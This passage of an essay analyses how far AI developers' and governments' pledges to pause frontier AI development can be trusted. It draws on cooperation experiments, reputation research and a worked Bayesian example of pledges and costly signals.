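In these experiments, the person who made the promise also decided whether to keep it. But in a company, one chief executive may announce a pause and a successor may end it without feeling guilt. The experiments also lasted about an hour, while a pause might last for years. Trust predicts cooperation less well between groups than between individuals.

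On *Golden Balls*, cooperation fell as the jackpot grew, then levelled off at about 45 percent for medium and large sums. But the largest jackpot was about $175,000, far less than an AI company or a superpower might gain by breaking a pause.

Companies and states have some advantages over game-show contestants because they have to deal with each other again and can bind themselves with contracts and laws. But being able to commit does not always help. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2010), in *Communication, Commitment, and Deception in Social Dilemmas*, had strangers play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and were surprised to find that cooperation was lower when players could publicly commit to their actions.

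A slowdown would also need several parties to keep their word. In an experiment with 3,003 Americans, Casal and colleagues arranged players in chains of five. Each player could either take a payment and end the game or pass. If all five passed, everyone did fairly well. When players had to declare what they would do, 78 percent of those who promised to pass kept their word, but only about 15 percent of chains reached the end, compared with 7 percent without promises. If each of five AI developers has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping a pause, the chance that all five keep it is only about 33 percent.

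### How leaders judge intentions

Leaders weigh evidence about their rivals less carefully than theorists would like. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. She found that leaders relied heavily on vivid evidence, especially their own meetings with the other side, and on information that fitted what they already believed. Their intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's military strength.

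Personal impressions can be badly wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man "who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. Six months later German troops occupied Prague. Reagan's impression of Gorbachev was more accurate. Their meetings helped persuade Reagan that Soviet aims were changing, while many American intelligence analysts still doubted it.

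If leaders judge AI in the same way, Trump and Xi will rely mostly on their conversations with each other, and their agencies will mostly count chips. Either method could mislead them, because a friendly summit is easy to stage and a state with many chips may still intend to hold back. Both governments would make fewer mistakes if they decided before the next summit what evidence would change their minds.

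### Whether a broken promise damages the next one

Political scientists disagree about how much a state's past conduct affects its credibility. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argues that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the adversary has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to do so, and pay little attention to whether it backed down before. Between 1958 and 1961, Khrushchev repeatedly threatened to end Western rights in Berlin but let his deadlines pass. Press argues that Western leaders still took him more seriously over time because Soviet nuclear strength was growing.

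Alex Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo disagree in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They point out that a state known for standing firm will face fewer crises, so studies of crises miss much of the effect of reputation. In a large set of international disputes, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Past conduct can also shape what leaders believe about a rival's interests, which Press treats separately.

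On Press' view, an observer should consider what Anthropic would gain by racing once a pause began to hurt, rather than dwell on the commitment it dropped in February. The other view is that dropping that commitment made Anthropic's next one less credible. But the research behind this second view is about threats, and a reputation for carrying out threats differs from a reputation for restraint.

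In *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, Goeschl and Soldà (2024) studied pledges in an online game modelled on climate change. Two participants played with a third who was either more or less trustworthy. Only the more trustworthy players could use their pledges to increase cooperation.

Some kinds of dishonesty, however, are poor evidence of whether someone will keep a promise. On *Golden Balls*, 41 percent of finalists had lied in the first round about the money they held. These lies did not predict whether a finalist would split the jackpot, and opponents did not hold them against the liar. Van den Assem and colleagues think players accepted such lies as part of the game, like bluffing in poker. An observer should therefore give most weight to past promises that resemble the new one. OpenAI reportedly failed to give its safety team the computing power it had promised,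 which is strong evidence about whether it would keep a new promise to reserve compute for safety. Google's decision to drop its pledge on weapons is weaker evidence about whether it would keep a pause.

### A worked example

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI companies. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company would keep a pause. This is the observer's prior, the belief held before new evidence. The company then pledges to pause if its rivals do. The observer thinks 90 percent of companies that would keep a pause would make this pledge, and so would 60 percent of companies that would not keep one.

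Among 1,000 such companies, 300 would keep a pause, and 270 of those would make the pledge. Of the other 700, 420 would also make it. So 690 companies would pledge, and 270 of them would keep their word. Seeing a company pledge therefore raises the observer's confidence that it would keep a pause from 30 to 39 percent.

Next the company does something expensive, such as delaying a large training run while its rivals carry on. Suppose 60 percent of keepers would do this but only 15 percent of non-keepers, whether or not they had made the pledge. Of the companies that pledged, 162 keepers and 63 non-keepers also take this step. Confidence that the company is a keeper rises to 162 out of 225, or 72 percent.

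In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a party should hold back only if it is at least 67 percent confident that its rival will. On these figures, the pledge alone leaves the observer's confidence far short of that threshold, but the pledge and the costly act together raise it just enough.

That result assumes the two signals are independent. Suppose instead that non-keepers delay training only as part of the publicity campaign that includes the pledge. The same 15 percent of them delay, or 105 companies, but all 105 have also pledged. Confidence then rises only to 61 percent (162 out of 267), which is below the threshold. If pledging keepers and pledging non-keepers were equally likely to delay, confidence would stay at 39 percent. A pledge, an essay and a brief delay from one company in the same month therefore deserve less weight than three independent pieces of evidence.

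An observer can learn more from a missing signal than from one that is sent. In this example, a company that refuses to make the pledge has only a 10 percent chance of being a keeper. If a company makes the pledge but then passes up a clear chance to take the costly step, the chance that it is a keeper falls to 23 percent, which is lower than before it pledged.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. An observer who starts at 10 percent reaches 40 percent after both independent signals, while one who starts at 50 percent reaches 60 percent after the pledge and 86 percent after both. Two reasonable people can therefore see the same evidence and disagree about whether to pause.

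The experiments show what realistic figures might look like. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often cooperators make a statement than defectors do. The pledge in the example has a ratio of 1.5 (90 divided by 60), and the costly act has a ratio of 4. The figures below follow from the published results:

| Experiment | Cooperators who promised | Defectors who promised | Ratio |
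|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg, free written messages | 73% | 26% | 2.9 |
| Turmunkh, "I will split" on *Golden Balls* | About 47% | About 27% | 1.7 |
| Casal and colleagues, declaration required | 93% | 59% | 1.6 |
| Casal and colleagues, promise optional | 79% | 34% | 2.4 |
| Casal and colleagues, promise optional with a fee | 37% | 11% | 3.3 |

The illustrative pledge is about as informative as a promise in the experiment where everyone had to declare something, which is a reasonable comparison for a company under public pressure to take a position. In Casal and colleagues' experiment, the ratio was higher when people could stay silent, and higher still when promising cost money. But people who paid to promise did not keep their word significantly more often than those who promised for free. The fee mainly kept people quiet, including many who went on to cooperate, so silence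 is weaker evidence of bad faith when promising is expensive.

### Observations that should count strongly

To judge a new piece of evidence, an observer can ask how much less likely it would be if the party meant to cheat. The table applies this test to things a company or a state might do:

| Observation | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company holds back a finished model while rivals keep releasing theirs | For | A company that only wanted to slow its rivals would gain little by falling behind them |
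| A company lets evaluators publish what they learn about its training, without a veto | For | Exposure hurts a company that cheats far more than one that complies |
| A company backs a law that would bind it and its future leaders | For | A new chief executive could not drop the promise alone |
| A company quietly rewords a policy | Against | A company with a good reason could explain it, and one that hides the change still gets credit for the old promise |
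| A company removes a limit just before reaching it | Against | It kept the promise only while the promise cost nothing |
| A state passes a law limiting its own developers | For | A later leader would need the legislature's help to undo it |
| A state leaves chips idle and lets its rival inspect them | For | It gives up the chance to use them secretly, and its rival would get warning of a restart |
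| A state promptly reports a serious accident at one of its own companies | For | A state using the agreement to hide its progress would want to keep the accident secret |
| A state moves researchers and chips to closed military sites after a deal | Against | Hidden capacity is most useful to a state that plans to cheat |

Some behaviour that looks suspicious should count for less, because honest states have reason to do it too. An honest state may refuse inspections for fear of spying, or prepare to resume development in case its rival cheats.

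Anthropic has come closest to meeting the tests that count in favour of trusting a pledge. It delayed the general sale of its Mythos-class models and gave up its veto over METR's findings, though it can still redact them. As of early December, neither the US nor the Chinese government was known to have taken any of the three steps that would count in a state's favour.

Anthropic's next decision will be a better test of its restraint than its last announcement. If its security and alignment work is not ready in January, postponing its next large training run again while OpenAI trains a stronger model would be good evidence of restraint. A METR report that Anthropic had started the run with that work unfinished would be strong evidence against restraint.

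### Why commentators disagree about the companies

The newsletter writer Alberto Romero gives Amodei's words more weight than most commentators do. He thinks Amodei is "mostly honest" and takes the September essay at face value, though he knows others read it as marketing for the share sale. He points out that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it. Romero also argues that a company can care about other things as well as profit. This supports starting with a higher prior. But his trust in Amodei does not make him more hopeful about an agreement. He expects no slowdown because both governments rejected the idea.

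Gary Marcus gives the companies much less credit. He thinks a company with no intention of slowing down would have done much the same as Anthropic, which would make the likelihood ratio in the worked example close to 1. David Sacks makes a similar argument when he describes Amodei's support for new laws as regulatory capture.

Zvi Mowshowitz is somewhere between them. He credits Anthropic's openness but doubts its promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely. Someone who agrees with him could accept everything Romero writes about Amodei's honesty and still refuse to rely on that promise for a year.

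The disagreement with Sacks is the easiest to settle with evidence. If Anthropic lobbied for a rule that would slow its own training more than its competitors', regulatory capture would be a poor explanation. If it supported strong rules in public and asked legislators to weaken them in private, as the Center for AI Safety says it has, Sacks would have a better case. Marcus' doubts are harder to resolve. Almost any short delay can bring good publicity, so he would need to see Anthropic give up something that good publicity could not make up for.

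### What a conditional pledge leaves untested

A company that says "we will pause if our rivals do" is claiming to prefer a mutual pause to racing alone. It also gives its critics a statement to quote if it later refuses, and tells its rivals what they would have to do. Several matching pledges could make a pause possible even though no company would go first.

The pledge does not show how the company would act once its rivals had stopped, when it would be most tempted to continue. Until the rivals stop, companies that would keep the promise behave the same as those that would break it.

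A company that makes a conditional pledge also risks very little if it expects the condition to fail. Suppose it would suffer a loss of 10 if its rivals paused and it publicly refused to follow. Its expected loss from an insincere pledge is 0.5 if it sees a 5 percent chance that they will pause, and 5 if it sees a 50 percent chance. A pledge conditional on China joining a worldwide pause is therefore weaker evidence than one conditional on a single named competitor agreeing to a delay next month.

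The condition can also provide an excuse for breaking the pledge. On *Golden Balls*, a player who said "I will split if you split" could steal and then claim to have expected the opponent to steal. Turmunkh thinks this is why such statements predicted so little. A company could likewise claim that its rivals had never really paused. This excuse would be harder to use if the pledge named the rivals, gave a date and let someone else decide whether they had complied.

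Rivals can test a conditional pledge cheaply by meeting a small version of the condition, such as a single three-week wait between releases.

Refusals are not fully reliable either, because a government that wants better terms for its restraint may start by rejecting a slowdown. Trump's September rejection of a slowdown lowered the chance of an agreement, but many leaders who signed arms treaties had earlier attacked the idea. An observer should therefore treat a refusal from a government that may be bargaining as weaker evidence than the company's refusal in the worked example.

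### How much confidence each step needs

A pledge that is too weak to justify a pause may still justify something smaller. A step is worth taking if the rival's chance of being sincere is at least

loss / (loss + gain),

where the loss is what the party suffers if the rival is insincere, and the gain is what it obtains if the rival is sincere. The figures for halting training come from the same assurance game as before. The others are illustrative.

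| Step | Loss if the rival is insincere | Gain if the rival is sincere | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join talks | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Delay one release for a few weeks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Halt frontier training | 2 | 1 | 67% |

An observer who starts with 30 percent confidence should join talks without waiting for a pledge. A pledge that raises confidence to 39 percent is just enough to justify a short delay. Halting training would also require the costly act, and the two signals would have to be largely independent. If falling behind would be so harmful that a party needed 96 percent confidence, both signals would still leave it far short.

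Each small step can also produce new evidence about the rival, but a patient cheat would comply with the early steps to break a more valuable promise later. Three weeks of compliance should therefore raise confidence only slightly. Compliance becomes stronger evidence as the steps become more demanding, because a party that plans to cheat has to give up more while it waits.

Talks can be risky too. If Washington had to suspend its chip controls to get Beijing to negotiate, its loss from trusting an insincere Beijing might rise from 0.1 to 1. It would then need 67 percent confidence that Beijing was sincere before talking, the same as for halting training. So far Washington has not had to choose between talks and chip controls, since the Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the new chip rule.
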